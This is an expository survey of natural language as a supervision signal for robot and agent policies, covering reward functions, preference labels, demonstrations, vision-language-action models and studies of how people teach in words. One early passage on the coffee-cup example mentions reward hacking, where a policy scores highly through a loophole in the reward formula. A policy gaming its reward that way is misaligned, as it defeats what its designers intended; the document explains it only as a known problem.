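# Natural language as a way to supervise learned robot and agent policies

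## What it means to supervise a robot through language

A robot that learns its behaviour needs some signal from people about which behaviour they want. People can write a formula that scores what the robot does, compare two attempts and pick the better one, do the task themselves while the robot records it, or say in words what they want and what went wrong. Engineers have mostly relied on the first three. Words seem an obvious addition because people use them to instruct each other, and many robots now take a typed or spoken instruction as an input. Whether words alone can provide all the supervision a robot needs is a harder question, and some terms are needed to state it precisely.

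### Policies, rewards and labels

People supervise a policy, the learned function that maps what a robot or software agent observes to what it does next. For a robot arm, the observation is usually one or more camera images plus the arm's position, and the output is a motor command. A rollout is one run of a policy on a task from start to finish. A policy is frozen once training has ended and its parameters no longer change.

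A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number. In reinforcement learning the robot tries things, the rule scores them, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored higher. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total for a rollout $\tau$ as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ is the state of the world at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action the robot takes there, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

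A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two rollouts is better. It contains no number, so something has to turn a pile of such judgements into a reward function. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each rollout has some hidden reward and that the person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

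This is the logistic function of the reward difference. If the two rollouts have equal reward, the person picks at random. If A's reward is higher by one unit, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by three units, about 95%. The model therefore allows for human mistakes, which are more likely when the rewards are close. Given a set of labels, a computer searches for the reward function that makes those labels most probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score highly on that function, just as it would on a handwritten one.

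A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. The policy can then be trained to reproduce the recorded actions. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been a good choice.

Language enters the formal picture late. When Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define a robot policy, they list the current observation as an input and mark the language instruction as optional. It stops being optional in the vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA starts out as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that reads images and text and answers in text. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it puts out motor commands. The first was Google's RT-2 in 2023, which treated robot actions as one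 more kind of text. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a VLA is

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

where $I_t$ are the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, $q_t$ is the robot's own physical state and $A_t$ is a short chunk of future actions. VLAs are not the only way to get from words to movement. Kadam and Parsa mention that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both general-purpose models, run robot arms by planning the task and writing control code for it.

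The training data for VLAs are mostly demonstrations with an instruction attached. The model $\pi_0$, for example, learned from about 10,000 hours of people steering robots remotely. In training, the instruction is useful only where the image leaves some doubt about which recorded behaviour should follow. If a kitchen scene always comes with the same task, a policy can fit the data well without using the instruction.

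### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table to a person, and an open laptop is in the way. Researchers have used versions of this set-up for years. It is simple to write down, and anyone can see that the arm might spill coffee on the laptop.

Start with the reward function. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a cup-carrying arm a formula with three terms. They wrote it as a cost to keep low; with the sign turned round it is a reward:

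$$R(\tau) = -\theta_1 \sum_t v_t^2 \;-\; \theta_2 \sum_t d_{\text{table}}(t) \;-\; \theta_3 \sum_t \max\{0,\, L - d_{\text{laptop}}(t)\}$$

The first term penalises speed $v_t$, the second penalises height above the table, and the third penalises being within a distance $L$ of the laptop. With $L$ at 30 centimetres, a cup 10 centimetres from the laptop receives a penalty of $20\theta_3$ at each step, where $\theta_3$ is the term's weight, and a cup 35 centimetres away receives none.

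This formula is precise, but writing it is a lot of work for someone who wants a coffee. They would have to choose the radius and three weights, give the robot some way to locate the laptop, and anticipate everything that matters. The formula has no term for tilt, so an arm that carried the cup upside down 31 centimetres from the laptop would lose no points for the spill. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem, reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly through a loophole without doing what the designer meant.

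A preference label takes far less work to give. The person watches two rollouts, one in which the cup passes right over the keyboard (A) and one in which it swings round (B), and clicks on B. But B may also have been slower, lower, or closer to the person's elbow, and the click does not show which difference mattered. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that such a label holds at most one bit of information about the person's intended reward, and that learning a single reward function this way often takes thousands of queries.

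To give a demonstration, the person takes the arm by the wrist and guides the cup round the laptop. This gives much more detail than a click, because it records a full path, with a speed and an angle at every moment. But the path does not show why the person chose it. Hwang and colleagues discuss almost the same example and observe that the curve fits a wish to avoid the laptop, a wish to stay close to the person, both, or a preference for curved paths. More demonstrations would narrow down the reason, but collecting them takes a lot of work. For their tests on a real arm, Hwang and colleagues had two experts guide the robot through 1,200 demonstrations to cover 50 preferences. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

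A person can say "Keep the cup away from the laptop" in two seconds, with no skill in robotics. Unlike the click or the curve, this instruction specifies both the object that matters and what to do about it, but it doesn't specify a radius. People often just say "stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, and Hwang and colleagues had to combine such remarks with a demonstration to work out which.

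In their set-up, how much a sentence conveys depends on how the listener interprets it. The simulated people care about up to five features: distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each can count for, count against or not count at all, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where none counts. Since a label gives at most one bit, no scheme can guarantee finding the right preference in fewer than eight labels, even if the person never makes a mistake. "Stay away from the laptop" can identify it in one sentence if the listener takes that as the complete preference. If the listener takes it as only one part and assumes nothing about the other four features, 81 candidates remain, and the sentence has given more information than one label could but less than two could.

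Supervising a robot that carries the cup also takes more than one kind of sentence. "Bring me the coffee" is a task instruction, which says what to do. "Carry it level" is a manner instruction, which says how to do it. "Further from the laptop" is a language correction, which makes sense only once there is a rollout to correct. "Coffee near electronics is bad" is a description. It gives no command, but a robot that could use it would also know to keep coffee away from phones and keyboards.

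### The claim

A sentence is more informative than a preference label because it can specify what was wrong, as well as that something was. It is also easier to give than a reward function or a demonstration, because it requires neither engineering nor the ability to do the task. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) made both arguments early on. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) likewise started from the observation that reward functions are hard to engineer, while people can simply describe what they want.

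The claim that language is the more informative form of feedback has since become close to common knowledge. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) make it in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* without measuring language against other forms of feedback. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, where people taught a robot either by comparing rollouts or by saying how a rollout should change. Language feedback was 11.3% more time-efficient, and its subjective scores were 23.9% higher on average. The advantage is real, but the time saving is fairly modest for a form of feedback that is supposed to be far more informative than choosing between two rollouts.

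The claim is that language conveys more than labels and takes less effort than the other two forms of supervision. It does not require a sentence to convey more than a demonstration, and a sentence clearly conveys less about the exact shape of a movement. Language is appealing because it conveys a decent amount for very little effort, which would be enough to make it the default if it worked everywhere.

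To be a general channel for supervision, language has to cover any task the robot could do, any fault in how it does the task, and any wish a person might have about it. A robot that responds only to "left", "right" and "slower" takes orders in English, but three buttons would work just as well. Kaufmann and colleagues call natural language a "versatile" form of feedback, which is true in that a person can say anything. But generality also requires the robot to respond sensibly to whatever the person says.

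The other property people hope for is structure, where the parts of a sentence map onto parts of the robot's problem. In "bring me the cup, but go slowly round the laptop", "the cup" and "the laptop" are objects, "bring me" sets a goal, "round the laptop" constrains the path and "slowly" describes the movement. Replacing "laptop" with "notebook" changes only one part. A preference label can't be edited this way because it has no separate parts. If a robot can use this structure, it can handle new sentences made from familiar parts, and that is the most plausible way for finite training to produce a general channel.

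A sentence can do its work at two different points. Engineers can convert it into a reward function or into preference labels and train the policy on those, in which case the words change the policy's parameters. Or the sentence can go straight into a frozen policy as an input, as it does in a VLA, and has to change the behaviour on the spot. Both routes depend on the same three conditions:

1. The person can put the wish into words.
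2. The robot's software ties those words to the right objects, features, rewards or movements. Researchers call this step grounding.
3. The policy changes its behaviour accordingly.

The first condition is often easy to meet. A person can say "Not over the laptop!" without having to think about the wording. It is much harder to describe the exact wrist angle you want in the last second before a handover, even if you can see at once that the current angle is wrong. And a person can describe a fault clearly without the description helping to fix it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two frozen VLAs on a set of simulated tasks into four kinds. An onlooker could usually say in one sentence what had gone wrong, but a sentence could repair only the kind of failure in which the arm reaches the right target and misjudges how far or how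 hard to move.

Grounding can fail because the robot misreads the words, as when it attaches "stay away" to the table, or because it has no representation of what the words refer to. Bobu and colleagues tested the second case with a robot that could reason about speed, the table and the laptop. They demonstrated a path chosen to keep the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot could not represent. Its estimate spread almost evenly over every combination of the three features it did know. A built-in measure of how well any of its hypotheses explained the input dropped to its lowest values, which gave the robot grounds to stop and ask. The instruction "keep it away from me" would have failed for the same reason. Most systems have no such measure and will settle on the closest meaning available to them, even if it fits poorly.

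Outsiders tend to take the third condition for granted. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed several objects within view and reach of a real robot arm and asked for a different one from the one that usually went with that scene. One VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed the task with the requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the usual object in 74.2%. For a second VLA, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. Yet a simple classifier could recover the name of the requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, so the request was encoded in the networks but rarely determined which object the arm used.

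To supervise a robot through language, a person needs the policy to respond to what they mean, not just to be affected by their words. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that a single edit to an instruction can significantly change how often a frozen policy succeeds, even when the goal stays the same. Such a policy is responding to something other than what the person meant.

Suppose a person gives an instruction to a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and the arm moves the cup straight over a laptop's keyboard. The person may have said only "careful" while thinking of the laptop, in which case the instruction needs to be clearer. They may have said "stay away" and the software picked the wrong object, in which case the grounding needs to improve. Or the instruction and grounding may both have been right, but the policy repeated a path it had followed many times in training, in which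 case the policy needs to change. The rollout looks the same in all three cases. People naturally respond by rephrasing the instruction, but that won't help much if the problem is the policy.

Success is just as hard to interpret. If the arm goes round the laptop, it may be following the sentence, or it may be repeating what it saw in every demonstration. Jiang and colleagues test this by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the words. They ask the robot to stay well clear of the laptop, then to pass close by, and compare the two rollouts. If the rollouts don't differ, the sentence played no part in the success. Someone still has to inspect the step between the sentence and the policy to learn whether the grounding was wrong or the policy ignored a correct one.

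## How people teach in words

Most systems that accept language expect commands, but people teaching a robot say other things too. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009) let people say whatever they liked to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. What participants said depended on how well the dinosaur had been doing. They also started talking before it had finished an action, and put a lot of emotion into their voices without being asked. To learn from talk like this, a robot must infer what the person wants from loose remarks.

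### Praise, orders and descriptions

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, collected unrestricted teaching in a form that a computer could learn from. They recruited 208 people online to play a game in 104 pairs. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot to one of four corners and pick up coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between -10 and 10 points. Colour determined whether a shape gained or lost points, and the type of shape determined how many, by a rule that varied from pair to pair. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each episode, the teacher typed whatever they liked into a chat box. Every pair played ten episodes, each with a new layout.

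The messages came in three forms. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of what the learner just did, such as "Good job". Imperative feedback states what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". Descriptive feedback is about the features, such as "Yellow is bad". Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers could send several messages at once. They are approximate because a trained classifier sorted the messages and made some mistakes.

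The low share of imperatives is probably specific to this game, where spelling out which objects to collect takes longer than typing "pink is good". In a kitchen, a command like "put the cup down" is already short. The way the mix changed over time is more likely to carry over to other settings. Teachers started with descriptions, moved to praise as the learners' scores rose, and went back to descriptions when the learners did badly on the sixth level. Education researchers call this scaffolding. Praise is little use to a learner who hasn't yet done anything well, so a robot that accepted only praise and criticism would miss the descriptions people give at the start, when it has learned the least.

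### From a remark to a number

Sumers and colleagues wanted one method that could learn from all three forms. Their starting point was that almost any remark has a sentiment, which is how positive or negative it is, and a target, which is what it is about. The method has three steps:

1. Find the sentiment. An off-the-shelf program called VADER scores the tone of each phrase from -1 to 1, and the learner multiplies the result by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" scores -16.
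2. Find the features. If the phrase is evaluative, the target is whatever the learner just collected. If it is imperative, the target is everything in the corner that the teacher mentioned. If it is descriptive, the target is the colours and shapes that the teacher named. The result is a list of numbers $f$, one per feature, which add up to 1.
3. Regress the sentiment on the features. The learner looks for the values $w$ that best explain the sentiments so far, assuming that

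$$\zeta = f^\top w + \text{noise}$$

where $\zeta$ is the sentiment and $w$ is how much the teacher likes or dislikes each feature. This does the same job as inverse reinforcement learning, with remarks in place of demonstrations.

The learner keeps a best guess about each feature and a variance, which measures how unsure it is. When a remark concerns a single feature, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{noise variance}}\,(\zeta - w_{\text{old}})$$

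The remark "Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of -16. If the learner's initial guess for yellow is 0 and its prior variance equals the noise variance, the guess moves halfway, to -8. Sumers and colleagues used a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of ½ in their experiment, so the guess moves 98% of the way, to -15.7. If the teacher then praised yellow just as strongly, the guess would return to 0.

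No object in the game was worth as little as -15.7. VADER measures how strongly people word things and has no access to the points. This error in scale matters less than it might, because the learner only has to identify the best corner, which requires values in roughly the right proportion.

Praise is harder to learn from. Suppose the learner has just collected three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent". With the same settings, the learner's guess for pink squares rises from 0 to about 20, and its guess for blue circles rises to about 7. If the blue circle actually lost points, the learner has learned something false that later remarks must correct. "Blue circles are bad" would have identified the right feature directly. A preference label has the same weakness as praise.

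### What people leave out

Sumers and colleagues called a learner that follows these steps "literal". They also built a "pragmatic" learner, which adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher mentions something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", the learner treats the remark as mild praise. If a teacher doesn't mention a feature, the learner lowers its guess for that feature's value, assuming people mention what matters. They trained a third learner, a small neural network, on the human pairs to predict the teacher's values directly from the words and the objects collected.

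They then paired 148 new people with the three artificial learners. Scores are the average percentage of the highest possible score over ten levels:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Human | 44.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Literal | 34.7 |

The pragmatic learner comes close to human learners, though the comparison isn't entirely fair to either. The humans saw their score after each level, which gave them an extra clue about the values, but they had to steer with the arrow keys under a time limit, while the artificial learners could calculate the best of the 124 possible sets of objects. The comparison between the pragmatic and literal learners is fairer, and the pragmatic learner's lead is too large to attribute to chance.

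The two assumptions helped most with descriptions. When Sumers and colleagues gave the learners only descriptive feedback and tested them on 100 other levels, the literal learner scored 40.6 and the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 from the same words. The neural network scored 53.2, but it mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment, such as "Yellow is bad", because they were rare in its training data.

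The literal and pragmatic learners both found the features using hand-written word lists, which would not work in a real kitchen. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. The system learns from a person who nudges a robot or a steering wheel and says something at the same time. The language model identifies which features the remark concerns and estimates how far each one's weight should shift, with a confidence for each shift. A Gaussian update much like the one above then combines the remark with the nudge.

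QuickLAP's main improvement is to set the noise variance according to the language model's confidence, whereas Sumers and colleagues used ½ for every remark, however vague. "Stay away from cones" therefore changes the weight for cones decisively, while "Stay away!" next to a cone and a puddle has a weaker effect, and the learned reward depends more on the nudge. In simulation, QuickLAP cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from nudges alone or with a simpler way of combining nudges and language.

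### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

The teachers in the shape game chose their own form of feedback. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out which form a helpful speaker should choose. Their answer depends on the horizon, the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing the sentence.

The setting is a mushroom-picking trip. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points and blue ones -2. Spots add 1 point, stripes take 1 off, and a solid red mushroom is worth nothing. A tourist visits one or more patches, each with three different mushrooms, and picks one mushroom from each patch. The guide can see only the first patch and says one thing, either an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") or a description ("green is +2"). For a horizon of $H$ patches, the value of an utterance $u$ is

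$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch that the guide can see, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all 84 patches that could come up.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a solid blue one. A tourist told "Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 point here. In other patches, the same tourist averages only 0.25, because just a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom and the tourist picks at random in the rest. A tourist told "Green is +2" has to pick at random in the first patch, which has no green mushroom, and earns -0.33 on average. In other patches, that tourist takes a green mushroom whenever there is one and earns about 1.29.

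For a single patch, the instruction scores 1 and the description scores -0.33. Over two patches the instruction still scores higher, with 0.63 per patch to the description's 0.48. Over four patches the description scores higher, with 0.88 to 0.44. The guide should give instructions to a tourist under close supervision and descriptions to one who will pick alone.

Instructions generalise badly here partly because the tourist doesn't try to generalise from them. When the mushroom named in the instruction is missing, the tourist picks at random. A person told to take the spotted red one would probably guess that spots are good, or at least not bad.

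### The pragmatic listener

Sumers and colleagues therefore built a listener that does try. A pragmatic listener infers what a speaker wants by asking why the speaker chose those words. The idea comes from linguistics. If Alice announces that she ate some of the cookies, people conclude that she didn't eat all of them, because then she would have said "all". For rewards, the listener uses Bayes' rule:

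$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

For each possible set of values $w$, the listener calculates how likely a helpful speaker with those values would be to say $u$. If the speaker says to take the spotted red mushroom, the listener infers that spots are more likely to be good, because a speaker who thought spots were bad would usually have suggested something else.

How far the listener should take that inference depends on the speaker's horizon, because a speaker thinking only about the present patch reveals little about any other. A listener that doesn't know the horizon can also estimate it from the words. Helpful speakers give instructions at short horizons and descriptions at long ones, so an instruction is evidence that the speaker had only the present patch in mind.

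To test this on people, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. Each tourist's itinerary showed whether they would visit zero, one or three more patches. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch in total and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, as the formula predicts.

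The literal listener scored 0.79 on future reward, which is the average reward per patch over all possible patches. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.94. A listener that knew every value would score 1.75 and one that picked at random would score 0, so a single utterance took the pragmatic listener a little over halfway from random choice to full knowledge. Wrong guesses about the horizon lowered the score to 0.83 for a listener that always assumed a single patch.

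The pragmatic listener scored 0.42 more points per patch than the literal listener on instructions, but 0.07 fewer on descriptions. In the shape game, by contrast, the pragmatic learner gained most on descriptions. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about speakers. The shape-game learner assumes that people mention what matters. The mushroom listener assumes that people say whatever will earn the tourist the most points, whether or not it is true, so given "spotted is +1" it still assigns +2 a considerable probability. The participants almost always told the truth, so taking their descriptions literally worked better. A pragmatic listener can therefore do worse than a literal one if its theory of why people say things is wrong.

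Sumers and colleagues also tested how much one utterance helps an agent that can learn from experience. They measured regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always picking the best mushroom. After 25 picks, an agent that learned only by trial and error had a regret of 12.14. With one utterance, regret was 10.23 for a literal listener, 9.55 for a pragmatic listener that had to infer the horizon, and 9.42, the best result, for a pragmatic listener that knew the horizon.

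A 22% reduction is decent for one sentence, but not dramatic. The simulation makes trial and error easy, since a bad mushroom loses the agent only a few points and the agent learns its value immediately, with little noise. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are arbitrary and that language would be worth more if learning alone were harder. If some mushrooms were deadly, for example, one sentence would help a great deal more.

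The literal listener also had to follow an instruction whenever the named mushroom was available, even after it had learned that another was better. This problem grew over time, and the listener kept losing points because 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best overall.

### Inferring preferences from free text

Participants in the mushroom study picked their utterances from drop-down menus. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested a pragmatic listener on sentences that people wrote themselves. In a two-player game, the customer had preferences about eight features of flights, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. The other player, the assistant, had to book the right flight out of three. In later rounds the assistant could guess the preferred flight or ask for another message. Asking reduced the score and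 a wrong guess reduced it much more, so customers had a reason to teach the assistant what they liked in general. The game produced 2,568 messages.

Some messages were only good for the choice at hand, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others were close to a full statement of preferences. Many were in between, like "one stop that is short". Lin and colleagues modelled the speaker as a mixture:

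$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w) + (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

The first part covers words people choose to get the right flight now, and the second covers words that describe their general preferences. The weight $\alpha$ has the same role as $1/H$ in the mushroom formula, except that Lin and colleagues fixed it at one half for everyone.

The test measured how often the inferred preferences led to the right choice among three new flights, where random guessing would get 33%. The mixture got 59.1%, a listener that used only the second part got 57.8%, and one that used only the first got 52.8%. This last listener works out which flight the person wants and then infers preferences from that flight, as Fu and colleagues did with tasks and demonstrations. It ignores the difference between "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" when both refer to the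 same one.

Most of the useful information was therefore in the words, and the flight they referred to added a little. The flight became more useful as the game went on. People kept mentioning the same one or two things they felt strongly about, while each new choice gave information about all eight features.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether modeling the speaker helps. Two versions that went straight from words to preferences, without modeling how likely a speaker would be to choose those words, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. This comparison is better evidence for pragmatic listening than the mushroom study, because the sentences were free text. Still, 59.1% is only about as good as knowing three of the eight features exactly and nothing about the other five. The test also used the 91 games in which the human players had scored highest, and so presumably communicated best.

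The listener was often limited by ambiguity in the sentence. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could mean that the person likes JetBlue, or the phrase could just be the easiest way to point to a cheap flight. A listener that knew which part of the mixture to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%.

### Known features and assigned wishes

These experiments make a person's wishes much easier to recover than they would be in a home. In the shape game, the mushroom study and the flight game, participants read their preferences off a screen, so they never had to work out what they wanted or revise it partway through. The rewards depended on a handful of features that both sides knew about, and Sumers and colleagues picked colours and shapes that are easy to name, unlike the angle of a wrist. The menus in the mushroom study also excluded vague sentences but included "green is +2", which no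 one would say while actually foraging.

Typing also removes prosody, the rhythm and tone of speech, which Knierim, Jain and colleagues argue agents should learn from too. The people who shouted at the dinosaur provided plenty of it. None of these learners had trouble acting on what they had learned, because each only had to choose from a short list of options.

Of these restrictions, researchers have since done most to relax the shared list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, which starts with a list that may be wrong and uses spoken or typed corrections to fix it. If a person tells a coffee-carrying arm "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer matters, such as distance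 from a wooden bowl. On a test where the correction called for widening a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, and a system that could only add features scored 0.59.

FLEX uses language only to identify which features matter, and learns how much they matter from demonstrations. It therefore ignores the added emphasis in "Stay even further away from the laptop". Twelve people tried it on a simulated arm and rated it better at understanding their intent than two simpler systems. But they too were assigned their preferences, which were sensible ones like keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to guess what a correction is about, and that guess fails when the preference is personal or counterintuitive. People with unusual preferences depend more on the robot understanding what they say, because a good default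 might already satisfy an ordinary preference.

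## How much a sentence can teach compared with a score

The listeners in the shape, mushroom and flight games each used a different rule for turning a remark into a reward, which makes it hard to compare a remark with a click or a demonstration. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one rule for every kind of feedback. They treat whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people usually choose an option that leads to high reward. The robot's conclusions therefore depend on the options the person passed over.

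### Feedback as a choice

If the person has reward function $R$ and can choose from the options $C$, the probability that they choose option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c^*)}[R(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\right)}$$

The grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into the rollout, or the spread of rollouts, that it stands for. This step is needed because a sentence has no reward of its own. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero they pick at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best.

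With a preference label, the options are the two rollouts, and for $\beta = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, so they chose one path over a huge number of others. With an off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing, so pressing it shows that the person would rather have the robot stand still than finish what it was doing.

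When the feedback is a sentence, the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and $\psi$ maps each instruction to a uniform distribution over the rollouts that comply with it. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm can pass over the laptop, go round it or stay put, and the person can say "go straight across", "stay away from the laptop" or "stop". Going round and staying put both comply with "stay away from the laptop", so a literal listener has no reason to prefer either.

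Two people might have said "stay away from the laptop". One wants the coffee and doesn't want the laptop damaged. For her, going round the laptop is worth 4, passing over it 1 and staying put 0. The other wants the arm to stay where it is, which is worth 4 to him, and the other two rollouts are worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the first person says the sentence about 67% of the time, and the second says it only 12% of the time because he would usually say "stop". If the robot initially gave the two people equal probability, it should now give the first 85% and bring the coffee.

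A pragmatic listener reasons the same way, and Jeon and colleagues point out that for language their formula is equivalent to the standard linguistic model of such a listener. A weakness of both is that the robot has to guess which options the person had in mind, and its conclusion can depend heavily on that guess. If the second person didn't know that the arm responds to "stop", the same sentence should leave the robot only 43% sure that it is dealing with the first person.

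Jeon and colleagues used their formula to study which kind of feedback a robot should request. In simulated grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, the reward depended on the colour of the squares the robot crossed. An algorithm requested feedback ten times, each time choosing the demonstration or comparison predicted to rule out the most candidate rewards. Across 50 hidden rewards, demonstrations were best at the start, when many candidate rewards remained. They soon stopped adding much, and comparisons became the better choice for fine-tuning.

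That experiment didn't include language, and its simulated people never made mistakes. A sentence might belong at the start with the demonstrations, since it can rule out whole families of rewards at once. But the formula alone doesn't show how many sentences a learner needs.

### Learning when the score is hidden

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out an answer to that question in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their set-up, an agent takes an action each round and gets text in return. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. As in the mushroom study, they measure success by regret.

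The agent considers a set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}$. Each hypothesis $\eta$ is a text description of the problem that determines the reward of every action and the feedback that action would receive. For a film recommender, one hypothesis might be that the user enjoys recent fantasy films. One hypothesis is true, and the agent looks for it by discarding those inconsistent with the feedback.

To do this it needs what Xu and colleagues call a hypothesis verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that returns 0 if feedback $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. They compare it to a unit test because it can disprove a hypothesis but not prove it.

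The paper gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads and reads "match". The verifier rules out 0 but can't tell which of the other two is correct. If the agent had instead read that it missed and that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier could have ruled out 0.5. "Match" or "miss" carries one bit of information, the same as the reward, and the longer message carries more.

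The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. The agent can work out the reward that any hypothesis implies, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
2. The agent has a verifier, so it can tell which hypotheses the feedback fits.
3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues then measure how hard a problem is by how long the agent can remain uncertain about rewards despite the feedback. An attempt is uncertain if two hypotheses that fit the feedback on all earlier attempts disagree about its reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest series in which every attempt is uncertain in this way. Rich feedback keeps the series short because, after a few sentences, the remaining hypotheses all agree about rewards.

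In symbols, action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n \le \epsilon^2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |R_\eta(a) - R_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $g_i$ is the extra penalty for believing $\eta$ when $\eta'$ is true. It is the average penalty for $\eta$ on the feedback to action $a_i$, minus the lowest average possible for any hypothesis. The left side holds when $\eta$ fits the feedback generated under $\eta'$ about as well as any hypothesis could. The right side holds when the two hypotheses assign roughly the same value to $a$. The dimension $\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell, \epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, no action is $\epsilon'$-transfer dependent on the ones before it.

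An older measure, the eluder dimension, is defined using only differences in reward and applies to agents that see their rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension is no larger than the old one, up to a scaling of the penalty, as long as the verifier can detect any difference in reward from the feedback. So text that includes everything in the score is never harder to learn from than the score. The result doesn't cover preference labels, demonstrations or instructions like "Stay away from the laptop", because none of these has to reveal how much reward anything earns.

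### A five-digit lock

Xu and colleagues consider a problem whose hidden solution has $L$ steps, with $S$ options for each. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. They had mathematical reasoning in mind, but a five-digit combination lock has the same structure, with $S = 10$ and $L = 5$.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension | Five-digit lock |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
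| Position of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 |
| Demonstration of the full solution | constant | 1 |

The last column is correct only up to constant factors. If the lock stays shut, each failure eliminates one combination out of 100,000. If someone says "the third digit is wrong", the learner knows that the first two are right and has at most nine other digits to try in third place. If they say "the third digit should be 7", each digit takes at most one failed attempt. If they open the lock while the learner watches, the learner sees the whole combination.

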